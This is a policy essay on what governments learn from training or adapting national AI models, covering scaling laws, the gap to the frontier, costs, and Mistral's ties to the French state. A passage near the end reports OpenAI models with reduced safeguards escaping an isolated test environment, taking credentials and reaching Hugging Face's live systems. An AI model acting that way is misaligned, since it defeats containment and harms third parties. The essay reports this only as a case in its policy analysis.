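Some lessons from training A.X K1 no longer applied when the team trained A.X K2. To save memory, a training program can discard intermediate results and recompute them when it needs them. Recomputing everything slowed A.X K1's training by tens of per cent, so the team recomputed only some results. For A.X K2, the team used chips with more memory, and full recomputation was faster because it made room for larger batches. If a country trains one model and then stops, its knowledge of methods will go out of date fairly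 quickly.

### Adapting a foreign model

Many national projects skip most of these steps by building on an existing model. CNAS tracks about 63 model projects, of which 25 disclose the model they built on. Fourteen use Meta's Llama, and the next most common suppliers are Mistral, Google and Alibaba. At least 21 other projects train from scratch, which leaves perhaps 15 whose starting point outsiders can't identify. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025, but CNAS now finds them in six countries. Projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates use Alibaba's Qwen. Kazakhstan built its AlemLLM with direct help from the Chinese company 01.AI, reportedly on a proprietary base model.

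The SEA-LION models, from Singapore's national programme AI Singapore, are an example of such a project. *OpenSeal* (2026) reports that earlier versions started from Llama, Qwen and two generations of Google's Gemma. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes the latest versions, which start from two Nvidia Nemotron 3 models with 30 billion and 120 billion parameters.

The team first continued training both models on Southeast Asian text, mixed with mathematics, code and reasoning data to preserve their existing skills. This took 32 H200 chips 114 hours for the smaller model and 187 hours for the larger one. In post-training, each model attempted tasks and received token-by-token feedback from a stronger "teacher" model, also from Nvidia. Finally, the team blended each result with a model that Nvidia had already post-trained. The final runs add up to about 13,000 GPU-hours, half a per cent of what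 A.X K1 needed on the same type of chip.

The results are impressive for that price. The larger model's average on the team's own tests in seven Southeast Asian languages rose from 49 to 63 out of 100. Its score rose from 22 to 56 in Tamil and from 5 to 31 in Burmese. The smaller model improved less, and some of its scores fell. It scored 53 on general knowledge in Malay, while two of Nvidia's own models of the same size scored 62 and 71. The team has learned that adaptation can damage a model as well as improve it, and a ministry that serves speakers of several languages would want to know in which languages the model got worse.

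The SEA-LION team has also learned that the original developer's choices limit how far a model can be adapted. The new models keep Nvidia's tokenizer, which needs about five times as many tokens for Khmer, Lao and Tamil as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. The team concludes that adding more text in these languages may bring diminishing returns. Changing the tokenizer would mean changing parameters that Nvidia had trained to work with it, so the team left that for later.

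An adapting team never designs the architecture or trains a model from random weights. It doesn't choose most of the text the model learned from, and the original developer may not disclose that text. The SEA-LION v4.8 team didn't make the model's tokenizer either. An adapting team also doesn't have to keep thousands of chips working together for months, or decide how to spend most of its budget based on a few small trials. It can't watch abilities appear during the first training pass, because its base model already has them. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), which describes adding Welsh to an existing open model, notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 models took 39.3 million GPU-hours to train. A ministry that builds on those models doesn't gain the experience of training them.

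Adapting teams may still know more about post-training than some teams that start from scratch. AI Singapore built a system that uses a single model to run about 3,000 agents at once on various tasks, and the system processed more than 100,000 sessions during training. The Apertus team, which had spent its effort on pretraining, listed reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers as future work. *Typhoon-S* (2026), on a Thai adaptation project, argues that nobody has yet validated a post-training recipe for national teams with limited resources. If so, these teams have to work out much of it themselves, which is harder but teaches them more.

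### Which kinds of knowledge each path yields

A government clearly learns more about inputs and costs by training a model from scratch than by adapting one. If its only experience is SEA-LION, it knows what adapting a model costs but could badly underestimate the cost of making one. Training from scratch also covers a wider range of methods, though a team that adapts models can explore post-training in more depth for the same money.

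Teams that adapt models probably learn more about the abilities of released models than teams that train from scratch. They have to compare possible bases before choosing one, and each new version gives them a reason to look again. AI Singapore, for example, can tell its government that an Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters was close to useless in Burmese. Teams that train from scratch also test competing models, but they have less reason to examine them closely because they won't build on them. Both kinds of team get most of this knowledge from testing, which a government could pay for separately.

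Neither path reveals unreleased models or developers' plans, except for what a supplier such as Nvidia chooses to share with an adapting team.

It is harder to say whether training or adapting a model teaches better judgement. SK Telecom's staff have seen an estimate taken from elsewhere prove wrong, a promising idea stop working at larger scale and a score change by 28 points between reports, so they should be good at questioning claims about training. Someone who has spent two years adapting models from four different companies may be better at questioning claims about products. A government would ideally consult both, though it is unclear how far either kind of experience applies to the most advanced models.

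### Whether a published recipe passes on the lessons

Switzerland's Apertus team published its training code, intermediate versions of the model, the scripts that recreate its data, and its training logs. Japan's *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) argues for this kind of openness because weights alone don't let others fully understand how a model acquired its abilities. If Switzerland and Japan give everything away, other governments might reasonably ask why they should pay to learn the same things.

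Governments can learn a lot from what other developers publish without training a model themselves. Anyone can now read that the Apertus run needs closer to 9 million GPU-hours than 6 million, or that a late switch to 8-bit numbers went wrong. CSCS and its suppliers traced one slowdown to control messages that got stuck behind other network traffic, and the fix is now part of a standard software library, so the next centre will not have the problem. SK Telecom relied heavily on other people's publications, taking its formulas for the learning rate and batch size from one paper and much of its architecture from others.

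SK Telecom took its expected speed from a DeepSeek paper, but its first configuration ran at a quarter of that speed. The paper may still have been accurate, because DeepSeek had a different network. SK Telecom had to test its own machines to learn how fast they would run, and it needed skilled people to work out why they were so slow. Published recipes are most useful to people with almost enough expertise to have written them. A ministry without such people can download everything released with Apertus and still learn very little.

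The people who train a national model can leave. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* lists 60 contributors and marks ten as having changed affiliation since the work. A published record at least preserves some of their knowledge for their successors.

Repeating part of a published training run is a cheaper way to learn about training than paying for a full run. To test its own design, the Swiss Apertus team trained it on the same text as OLMo 2, an American model with published training data, in the same order for the first 20,000 steps. The version with 1 billion parameters matched OLMo 2's loss with 46 per cent fewer tokens. By the rule of thumb, this replay took about 2.4 × 10^20 operations. That would be a little over 200 GPU-hours at the speed per chip of the main Apertus run, and perhaps a few times that in practice. Almost any government could afford to have a few engineers repeat parts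 of Apertus in this way. They would learn how to run trials and read a loss curve, though not how to keep 4,096 chips working for three months.

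## How far lessons from smaller models carry to the leading ones

Engineers who have trained Apertus or A.X K1 know those models well, but a government mostly wants to know about models built by others. How much the engineers' experience helps depends on how much the models differ and which properties of a large model can be predicted from a small one.

### The gap in late 2026

Mistral Large 4, released in October 2026, is probably the strongest model from any country outside the United States and China. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. When version 5 of the index launched in late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57. The best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 46. In November, Anthropic's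 Claude Fable 5.2 raised the top score to 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Mistral Large 4 has 26 points in Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*, 39 behind the leader and 20 behind Kimi. Other national models are presumably further behind.

Mistral hasn't published the model's training compute, but a rough estimate is possible. Mistral reports using 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell GPUs, and Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, gives the training time as roughly two months. SK Telecom's figures for A.X K2 imply about 550 trillion operations per second for each chip of the same generation. At that speed, Mistral's run comes to

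3,800 chips × 60 days × 86,400 seconds × 5.5 × 10^14 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

This could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since nobody outside Mistral knows how well it used its chips.

The research group Epoch AI estimated that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. That is about 45 times the total for Mistral's latest model, or 1.7 orders of magnitude (powers of ten). Apertus is 1.9 orders of magnitude below Grok 4, and A.X K1 is about 2.4 below. Epoch also finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, so a 45-fold gap is about 2.4 years of growth. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the compute used for Mistral's latest model is roughly where the trend stood in early 2023.

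In ability the gap is much smaller. Epoch AI also publishes a Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale by combining their results on many tests. Its figures for five models show how loosely scores follow compute:

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (US) | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.8 |
| Grok 4 (US) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.1 |
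| GPT-5 (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 (China) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (China) | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 |

DeepSeek nearly matched GPT-5's score eight months later with about a seventh of the compute, and GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4, which had used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5. Epoch calls its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but even if they were far off, the scores would still not track compute.

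Researchers usually express a gap in ability as the time since a leading model first reached the same score. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 in June 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.4 seven months earlier. Epoch AI has found that Chinese models have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. For open-weight models in early 2026, it found an average lag of four months.

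The measured gap between open models and the leading ones depends heavily on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on those with private questions. Similarly, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader under the previous version of Artificial Analysis's index but 12 points behind under version 5, which relies mostly on private questions or answers and gives more weight to long practical tasks. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide.

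No published estimate of Mistral's own lag seems to exist, but a comparison with GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, gives a rough idea. Yang (2026) reports in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* that GLM-5.3 scored 32 on version 5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber ability. Mistral Large 4 is about level with GLM-5.3 in coding and somewhat weaker overall. A lag of eight months to a year seems a fair guess, which would mean that Europe has not narrowed the gap much since late 2025.

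### Scaling laws and a worked extrapolation

A developer that is about to spend months on a training run wants to know roughly how good the model will be. The best-known scaling law for this purpose comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Arthur Mensch, the third author, later co-founded Mistral. They trained over 400 models, the largest with 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

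L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain even with unlimited parameters and data, because text is not perfectly predictable. The other four constants describe how quickly the loss falls as the model and the data grow. The team's fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

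Suppose a national laboratory trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens, which takes 1.2 × 10^20 operations. The formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58.

A model with 300 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens would take 1.1 × 10^25 operations, the same as the estimate for Mistral Large 4:

L = 1.69 + 0.05 + 0.11 = 1.85.

With 2 trillion parameters and 40 trillion tokens, the compute would be close to Grok 4's:

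L = 1.69 + 0.03 + 0.06 = 1.78.

These are hypothetical dense models, so the numbers are not predictions for Mistral or xAI. But they illustrate how, at the frontier, a large increase in compute can lower the loss only slightly. Going from the second model to the third takes 44 times as much compute and lowers the loss by only 0.07.

Small errors in the fit matter a lot at that end of the curve. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed part of the original data in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and fitted the same formula again. Their constants give a loss of 2.53 for the smallest of the three models, 1.91 for the middle one and 1.86 for the largest. The two fits disagree about the largest model by 0.08, which is more than the improvement either one predicts from 44 times as much compute. A team with a small cluster can establish that the loss keeps falling smoothly, but it can't be nearly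 as sure what the loss will be two orders of magnitude further along the curve.

The formula also covers only the initial training on text, and leading developers now make much of their progress after that stage. Mistral gave its model three more weeks of reinforcement learning between the preview and the final release, and its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 28 to 41 per cent with no change in the number of parameters. How long a model reasons before answering also matters. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores from 43 at the lowest reasoning setting to 57 at the highest, all for the same weights. The model produced about five times as much text at the highest setting as at the lowest.

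A lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful product either. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, was a very large model that many people found disappointing. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said that OpenAI probably thought it was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. If OpenAI could be surprised by its own model, a ministry's engineers are unlikely to predict a large model's usefulness any better from a formula and a few small training runs.

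### Predicting task scores and dangerous abilities

OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results well from much smaller models. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes forecasting the model's final loss from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and its score on part of a programming test from models that used at most a thousandth. But OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict.

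Later studies suggest that many tests do not show as regular a trend as this programming test. Lourie, Hu and Cho, in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), reviewed existing data and found that the improvement in task scores as the loss falls closely fit a simple, predictable trend only 39 per cent of the time. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as using different validation text, could change the trend completely.

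Ranking options is easier than predicting a score. In *DataDecide* (2025), Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 collections of text. Results from models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two collections was better for a model with 1 billion parameters in about 80 per cent of comparisons. That is useful to a team choosing data, but the larger model was still tiny compared with the leading ones, and a wrong choice could be expensive in a large run.

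Reinforcement learning has its own scaling curves. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study them for *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). With a stable training recipe, they could predict the performance of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early part. But recipes levelled off at different levels of performance, and some that looked better at first ended up worse. A team that can run only the first few thousand GPU-hours may therefore pick the wrong recipe and underestimate what reinforcement learning can achieve.

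A mistaken extrapolation would harm a government most if it concerned dangerous abilities, and the evidence from 2026 isn't encouraging. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came within three points of Claude Fable 5 on the general index in July. *Sovereign by necessity?* gives the results of tests that month in which the British and American governments compared the Chinese model's hacking ability with that of leading closed models. One test contained 41 recent security flaws in the software that runs programs inside web browsers. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for an average of twenty flaws. It also completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models.

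An official who used Kimi K3 as a stand-in for the frontier would have been nearly right about general ability but badly wrong about browser attacks. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers wouldn't have seen those models' full ability, which makes the frontier harder for outsiders to judge. The comparison is also between models from different developers, not small and large versions of one model. A national laboratory has to compare across developers too, because it never has a frontier-sized version of its own model to check.

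Open models catch up with the leading ones. In October, Epoch's researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published but not yet distributed security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at about $1,000 each. By then anyone with enough hardware could study this ability first-hand, though several months after the leading developers had it.

### Absorptive capacity and secrecy

Building a weaker model might still help a government understand what the leading developers reveal. Economists have a simple model of how this works for firms, from Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal's *Innovation and Learning* (1989):

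z = M + γ(θΣM_other + T)

Here *z* is what a firm adds to its stock of knowledge in a given period. *M* is its own research, and ΣM_other is the total research of its rivals. θ (theta), between 0 and 1, is the share of the rivals' research that leaks out through publications, products and departing staff. *T* is knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research. γ (gamma), also between 0 and 1, is the firm's absorptive capacity, the share of this available knowledge that it can understand and use.

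Cohen and Levinthal assumed that γ, the share of outside knowledge a firm can use, rises with the firm's own research, but with diminishing returns. Research therefore benefits a firm both through its own discoveries and by helping it learn from others. The second benefit is larger when outside knowledge is hard to use without practice, as training recipes seem to be.

To illustrate the effect of secrecy with invented numbers, suppose a national laboratory does 1 unit of research a year, the frontier developers together do 100, and universities do 10. A skilled laboratory can absorb 60 per cent of the available research, and an unskilled one 10 per cent.

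| | Developers reveal half (θ = 0.5) | Developers reveal a twentieth (θ = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled (γ = 0.6) | 1 + 0.6 × (50 + 10) = 37 | 1 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 10 |
| Unskilled (γ = 0.1) | 1 + 0.1 × (50 + 10) = 7 | 1 + 0.1 × (5 + 10) = 2.5 |

Secrecy cuts what the skilled laboratory learns by almost three-quarters. It also cuts the advantage of being skilled from 30 units to 7.5. The case for building a national model as a form of training therefore weakens as frontier developers publish less.

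The original model uses a single θ for the whole industry, which fits AI poorly. Suppose open developers, mostly Chinese, do 20 of the 100 units of research and reveal half of it, while closed developers do the other 80 and reveal a twentieth. The skilled laboratory then learns 1 + 0.6 × (10 + 4 + 10) = 15.4 units. More than 40 per cent of the outside knowledge it absorbs comes from developers who do a fifth of the research, so its picture of AI would lean heavily towards what DeepSeek and Moonshot do.

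Hiring people from leading laboratories also raises θ. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht calls hiring their former employees "basically somewhat legal industrial espionage", because they bring unpublished techniques with them. He expects governments to learn less this way as the companies limit what each employee knows. A government that hires two or three such people may learn more about methods than it would from a mid-sized training run, at least until their knowledge goes out of date.

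Applying Cohen and Levinthal's work to governments is an analogy, because they were explaining why firms pay for research and tested their ideas on American manufacturers. A firm's engineers usually work for the people who decide how to use their knowledge, whereas engineers on a national AI model often don't work for the ministry. Cohen and Levinthal's model also treats all knowledge as a single quantity, but a ministry could learn a lot about training data without learning anything about a developer's next release.

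### What a team behind the frontier cannot see

Much of the missing knowledge concerns post-training. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that reinforcement learning on feedback from live users may help closed developers dominate open-weight models. A national team without a popular product can't find out how well this works. Mistral is better placed to learn this than a public laboratory because it has paying customers and trained Large 4 with companies in finance, manufacturing and other industries.

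Unreleased models are even harder to learn about. As long as anyone can buy access to the best models, a team behind the frontier can at least use them, measure them and train its own models on their answers (distillation). Leicht points out that if only the US government and a few favoured customers have access, those teams can no longer do any of this, or even guess what the best models look like. Features and Targets describes access to Anthropic's Mythos as unusually binary, meaning an organisation either has it or doesn't. The US Treasury Secretary reportedly told the Japanese government during a visit to Japan that selected Japanese banks would get access.

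Even after a model is released, tests may not show what it can do. Mistral Large 4 scored 82 per cent on a test of reproducing a real security flaw and then repairing it. By Mistral's account, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused the task. A ministry running that test through an ordinary subscription would learn about the companies' safeguards but almost nothing about those models' skill.

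Relying on weaker models also limits what a team can learn about very large groups of agents. AI Singapore ran 3,000 agents at once, which shows that a modest team can learn to manage many agents, but they all used a weaker model. Stronger agents might cooperate, deceive or break out of their test environment in ways that weaker ones can't. In July 2026, several OpenAI models with reduced safeguards got out of a test environment that the company thought was isolated. They obtained credentials, found a previously unknown security flaw and reached the live systems of another company, Hugging Face. Outsiders learned about this because OpenAI disclosed it. *Sovereign by necessity?* argues that the failure was mainly one of containment, which any organisation can practise on its own computers. That is a fair point, but a team can only find out whether its containment holds against a strong model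 by testing it with one.

Cost adds to the problem. Each task in the Intelligence Index costs about $2 with Mistral Large 4 and $26.50 with Claude Fable 5.2. Even if the developer allowed it, an organisation that wanted to watch thousands of the best agents work for days would need a large budget.

The laboratories' use of AI in their own research may be the most important thing that outsiders can't measure. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling roughly every month. This value measures what the agents would cost at normal prices, not how much they speed up the research. Some of the work may be trivial or replace cheap labour. An outside team could measure how agents affect its own research, but only with models its supplier lets it use. Leicht notes that Anthropic already restricts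 the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier language models.

### Judging timelines

To predict when AI will be able to do a particular job, officials need to know how fast the frontier is moving. Experience with smaller models helps with part of this. An engineer who has fitted scaling laws will ask whether a forecast concerns loss or performance on actual tasks, how much compute it assumes, and whether anyone could pay for it. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the cost of frontier AI grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At the top of that range, today's cost would rise more than fortyfold in three years, so anyone who simply extends the trend needs to explain where the money would come from.

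The same engineer has little idea whether AI is speeding up research inside the leading companies. If OpenAI's use of coding agents kept doubling every month for seven months, it would grow 128-fold. That pace probably can't last, but changes that fast could make a seven-month-old view of these companies badly misleading. A national team that doesn't use agents much might conclude from its own steady progress that the next two years will resemble the last two.

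Leading companies may also keep failed runs and abandoned ideas secret, and outsiders may mistake their silence for confidence. A government that cannot see unpublished work should therefore widen the range of its forecasts in both directions, but give more attention to the possibility of faster progress, which would leave less time to prepare.

Regularly testing released models gives a better picture of how fast AI is improving than training one national model every year or two. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre tested the best public models on a simulated attack on a company over eighteen months. At the start the models made almost no progress, but by early 2026 the best one completed more than half of the attack, for about £65 an attempt.

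A national model can even make a government slower to react. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht imagines ministers who have put a few hundred million into a frontier project and hear from its staff that it is going well. When a development abroad ought to worry them, they wait another year because admitting failure would be embarrassing. He offers this as a warning rather than a finding, but the conflict of interest is real, because the people with the most relevant experience often depend on the project for their salaries.

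### Small experiments and Chinese followers

Engineers who work on smaller models have two good reasons to think their lessons carry over to the leading ones. The leading laboratories also learn from small experiments, and Chinese developers have come close to matching those laboratories with much less compute.

Every AI company tests some ideas only on smaller models. An experiment with a thousandth of Grok 4's compute would take 5 × 10^23 operations, about a quarter of what SK Telecom used for A.X K1. National teams can therefore run many experiments of the same size as those that guide frontier models. Researchers who run such experiments at OpenAI or Google often learned how on small university clusters, and the basic skills of reading a loss curve or noticing a contaminated test carry over to larger models.

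A frontier laboratory uses small experiments to predict how a large model will turn out, then trains the large model and finds out which predictions were wrong. Over several generations of models, it learns which small experiments to trust. A national team can check its predictions only up to the size of its own largest run. The Swiss team has trained a model with 70 billion parameters, but has no way of finding out what would have happened with 2 trillion. The leading companies also run far more trials.

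The Chinese example is stronger. By these estimates, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 used no more compute than Mistral Large 4, and they were close in capability to American models from mid-2025. A government could reasonably conclude that its engineers need one or two good ideas to match the frontier's methods, rather than a hundred times more compute. It might also conclude that lessons about using chips efficiently, which frontier developers with plenty of chips may neglect, are valuable in themselves.

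It is uncertain how much of this success depended on the leaders. Leicht describes fast followers as combining genuine innovation with quick replication and "shameless distillation". To the extent that a developer trained its model on American models' answers, its compute figure leaves out work that an American company paid for. *Features and Targets* adds that fear of distillation has already led Anthropic to demand stricter checks on research organisations and start-ups. If such restrictions work, the next follower may need more compute to get equally close to the leaders. The Chinese companies also have large, experienced teams, so a ministry's first attempt with the same 10^25 operations might not come close to their results.

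### What closing the gap would cost

A government could avoid the problem of extrapolation by building a frontier model. Leicht's estimate of $500 billion over four years is a guess, as he readily admits, but he breaks it down far enough for others to check:

| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Chips and secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Keeping political support, such as electricity subsidies and payments to host regions | 80 |
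| Staff | 65 |
| Rented and repurposed computing power at the start | 25 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Access to foreign AI agents | 3 |

The staff budget looks generous, since it includes $10 billion for 150 senior researchers who would cost less than $5 billion at Leicht's own rate of $5–8 million a year each. The much larger computing budget may be too low. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure between July and September 2026, and that its compute spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, Anthropic would pass Leicht's computing budget of about $70–75 billion a year in well under a year. The comparison exaggerates the shortfall, because Anthropic has to serve customers and a new project at first would not. Still, $500 billion might be enough to reach today's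 frontier but not the frontier in four years' time.

Leicht thinks no single country could do this. He proposes a coalition with the EU, Canada and Australia at its core, which would still need American consent for its chips. If the project went well, it might deploy a frontier model about two years after launch. Its members would gain knowledge they can't get any other way, including about agents and research inside a leading laboratory, although he wants a separate group of officials from each country to act as go-betweens. Nobody would spend that much just to be better informed. Leicht expects the project won't happen.

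*Features and Targets* argues for a cheaper goal. A state-backed laboratory would try to improve on the best open models, while the country continued to buy American ones for most purposes. If access to the American models were cut off or restricted, the national model would be an "always-on fallback". Mistral Large 4 gives an idea of the scale, since Mistral trained it on about one eight-hundredth of the chips in Leicht's plan.

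Leicht objects that if the United States locks away its best models, a fallback that is months behind won't protect anyone against those who have them, and if it doesn't, countries may as well import. This is persuasive when access is all or nothing, but Features and Targets point out that it can be partial. An American company could slow the service, cap its use or withhold one kind of ability, and an alternative of tolerable quality would then give a country some leverage in negotiations. Leicht accepts a limited version of the idea in *Import Imperatives*, where he suggests that European allies might keep a developer like Mistral as a joint fallback.

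The essay compares national models to South Korea's steel industry. In 1969 the World Bank advised against building a Korean steel mill because the country had no comparative advantage, but by 1981 it was calling POSCO, the company that built one, the most efficient steel producer in the world. POSCO is a good example of learning by doing, but its future rivals in Japan helped build the mill and train its workers. In Cohen and Levinthal's terms, θ, the share of competitors' knowledge that spills over to others, was high. American AI companies have shown no similar willingness to teach their competitors.

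A fallback model would still let a government's own testers remove the safeguards, watch the model attempt dangerous tasks and repeat the experiment whenever they liked, without asking a foreign company. Imported models don't allow this. The testers would be studying abilities that the leading models had a year earlier, which is late for a warning but still useful while those abilities are spreading to everyone else.

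## France and Mistral: a national champion as adviser

A government that cannot build a frontier model can still seek advice from the people in its country who come closest to doing so. In France those people work for Mistral, which Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded in April 2023. They know far more about AI than most officials do, and consulting them takes little effort. But Mistral also sells AI to the French state and competes with the American companies that the state most needs to understand.

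### How Mistral's knowledge can reach the state

Mistral's closest working tie to the state is probably with the armed forces. The Ministère des Armées announced in March 2025 that its AI agency, AMIAD, had signed a protocol with Mistral to build closer strategic ties. A three-year framework agreement followed in December, and AMIAD oversees it, according to Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making*. Marchandon (2026), in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, reports that the forces and attached bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission can use Mistral's models, software and services, which will run on France's own infrastructure. Mistral (2026) also describes joint research with AMIAD on robotics, embedded systems and models that handle more than text. Military engineers can measure the models'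 reliability by running them on their own machines, and the joint research should teach them some of Mistral's methods, though they won't learn much about Anthropic or OpenAI this way.

Civil servants mostly meet Mistral as users. The Ministère de l’économie's *Convention de délégation de gestion* (2025) provided for DINUM, the state's digital directorate, to test Mistral's proprietary models in several products until June 2026. In May 2026 David Amiel, the minister for public accounts, told a National Assembly inquiry that 10,000 civil servants were trying out an assistant that runs on Mistral's best models (Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 46* (2026)). The next month the government began giving several AI tools to all state employees and barred them from using tools such as ChatGPT, according to Imperatrice's *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* (2026). The ban protects sensitive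 data but limits what officials learn about AI. Those who use only Mistral at work will get a good idea of its models' abilities, but may assume that these represent AI as a whole.

Public investment is harder to trace. Mensch told the same inquiry that Bpifrance, the state investment bank, has a seat on the board. He was answering a question about Campus IA, a giant data-centre project near Paris in which Mistral has a very small share, so he may have meant that project's board rather than Mistral's. A state director at Mistral would see its budgets and plans, which is more access than any contract offers. But a state that owns shares also gains when people believe in the company, and the shares have become valuable. Mensch gave Mistral's valuation as €12 billion in May, and by September it was above €21 billion, according to FW.MEDIA's *Avec 3 milliards d’euros, MISTRAL change de métier*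 (2026).

Some people have worked for both the state and Mistral. Cédric O advised the president and prime minister on the digital economy from 2017 and was the junior minister for digital affairs from March 2019 to May 2022. In April 2023 he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting firm, and he advised it on public affairs until February 2024. These dates come from the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of his hearing. Mistral clearly gained someone who knew how the state works, but it is less clear that the state learned anything about AI in return.

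### What Mensch told the deputies about costs

The inquiry into France's dependence on foreign digital technology held nearly fifty hearings. Mensch testified under oath on 12 May 2026, in a ninety-minute hearing attended by five deputies. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) gives the whole exchange.

Most usefully, Mensch said that a gigawatt of AI computing, including the graphics processors, requires a $50 billion investment over five years, or about $10 billion a year. A company that runs it well can earn roughly $20 billion a year from it, leaving a gross margin of about 50 per cent that helps pay for training. Electricity makes up about a tenth of the total cost of producing tokens.

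An official could check most of this. A tenth of $10 billion a year would be $1 billion for electricity. A gigawatt running all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, so the price would be about $114 per megawatt-hour, which is believable. The investment figure is broadly in line with what JUPITER and Isambard-AI cost for their size. It is about three times SoftBank's figure for its French data centres, which makes it more likely that SoftBank's total leaves out most of the chips.

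Mensch said that Mistral needs tens of megawatts for training and that one GPU takes about 2 kilowatts. At that rate, the 3,800 GPUs that Mistral later reported using for Large 4 would draw about 8 megawatts, less than JUPITER draws. Mistral may use most of the capacity for experiments, post-training and other models, or Mensch may have been thinking of the next generation. Either way, an official who looked only at the published training run could underestimate how much power a developer needs.

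Mistral was spending €1 billion on research and development in 2026, and Mensch hoped to have a gigawatt of computing by 2029, which he said would still not be enough. Anthropic spent almost ten times Mistral's annual research and development budget on computing and infrastructure in a single quarter. Deputies who made the comparison would also have learned how far their adviser's company was behind the companies he was describing.

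Some of Mensch's figures are inconsistent. According to the record, he spoke of selling "20 billion tokens" a year from a gigawatt for 20 billion in revenue. At the price he had just quoted, €3 per million output tokens, they would bring in €60,000. This was presumably a slip, but his totals for Europe are a bigger problem. He first said that within three to four years Europeans would spend a tenth of their wage bill on AI, or about 1 trillion a year. He later put the figure at 8 trillion, which would be four-fifths of the same wage bill. He also tried to derive the 8 trillion from €10,000 for each of 400 million people, but that comes to 4 trillion. No deputy questioned these totals, although a plan for power stations could depend on which one is right.

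Mensch used the large numbers to argue that governments should concentrate their orders on European AI, and warned that in two years it would be too late. By his estimate, the French public sector already provided about 10 per cent of Mistral's revenue and all public customers together about 20 per cent, at least for software. His commercial interest doesn't make the figure for the cost of a gigawatt wrong, and several of his figures pass an independent check. His demand forecasts are the least consistent of the figures and would help his sales most.

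### The question about Mythos

Philippe Latombe, the inquiry's president, asked Mensch whether he had been able to get access to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had caused alarm since April, and whether it was as powerful as people said. The head of the French cyber agency had told the inquiry that he hadn't used it himself. Latombe asked this among questions about military ethics, job losses, investment and distillation, which made it easy to answer only in part.

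Mensch replied that one of Mistral's American competitors was very good at the "marketing of fear". He said that models' ability to program, orchestrate attacks, find vulnerabilities and suggest ways to exploit them had been rising linearly and predictably for six months, at every company at the same time. Another American competitor and some Chinese developers had models that did exactly the same thing, he said, and Mistral's own models could find all the vulnerabilities credited to Mythos. He added that Mistral was helping its customers with such work, and that the subject was one more reason for France to control the technology. Letting Mythos scan the French army's code was unthinkable, he argued, because the dependence would be irreversible.

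He never said whether he had used Mythos, and nobody asked again.

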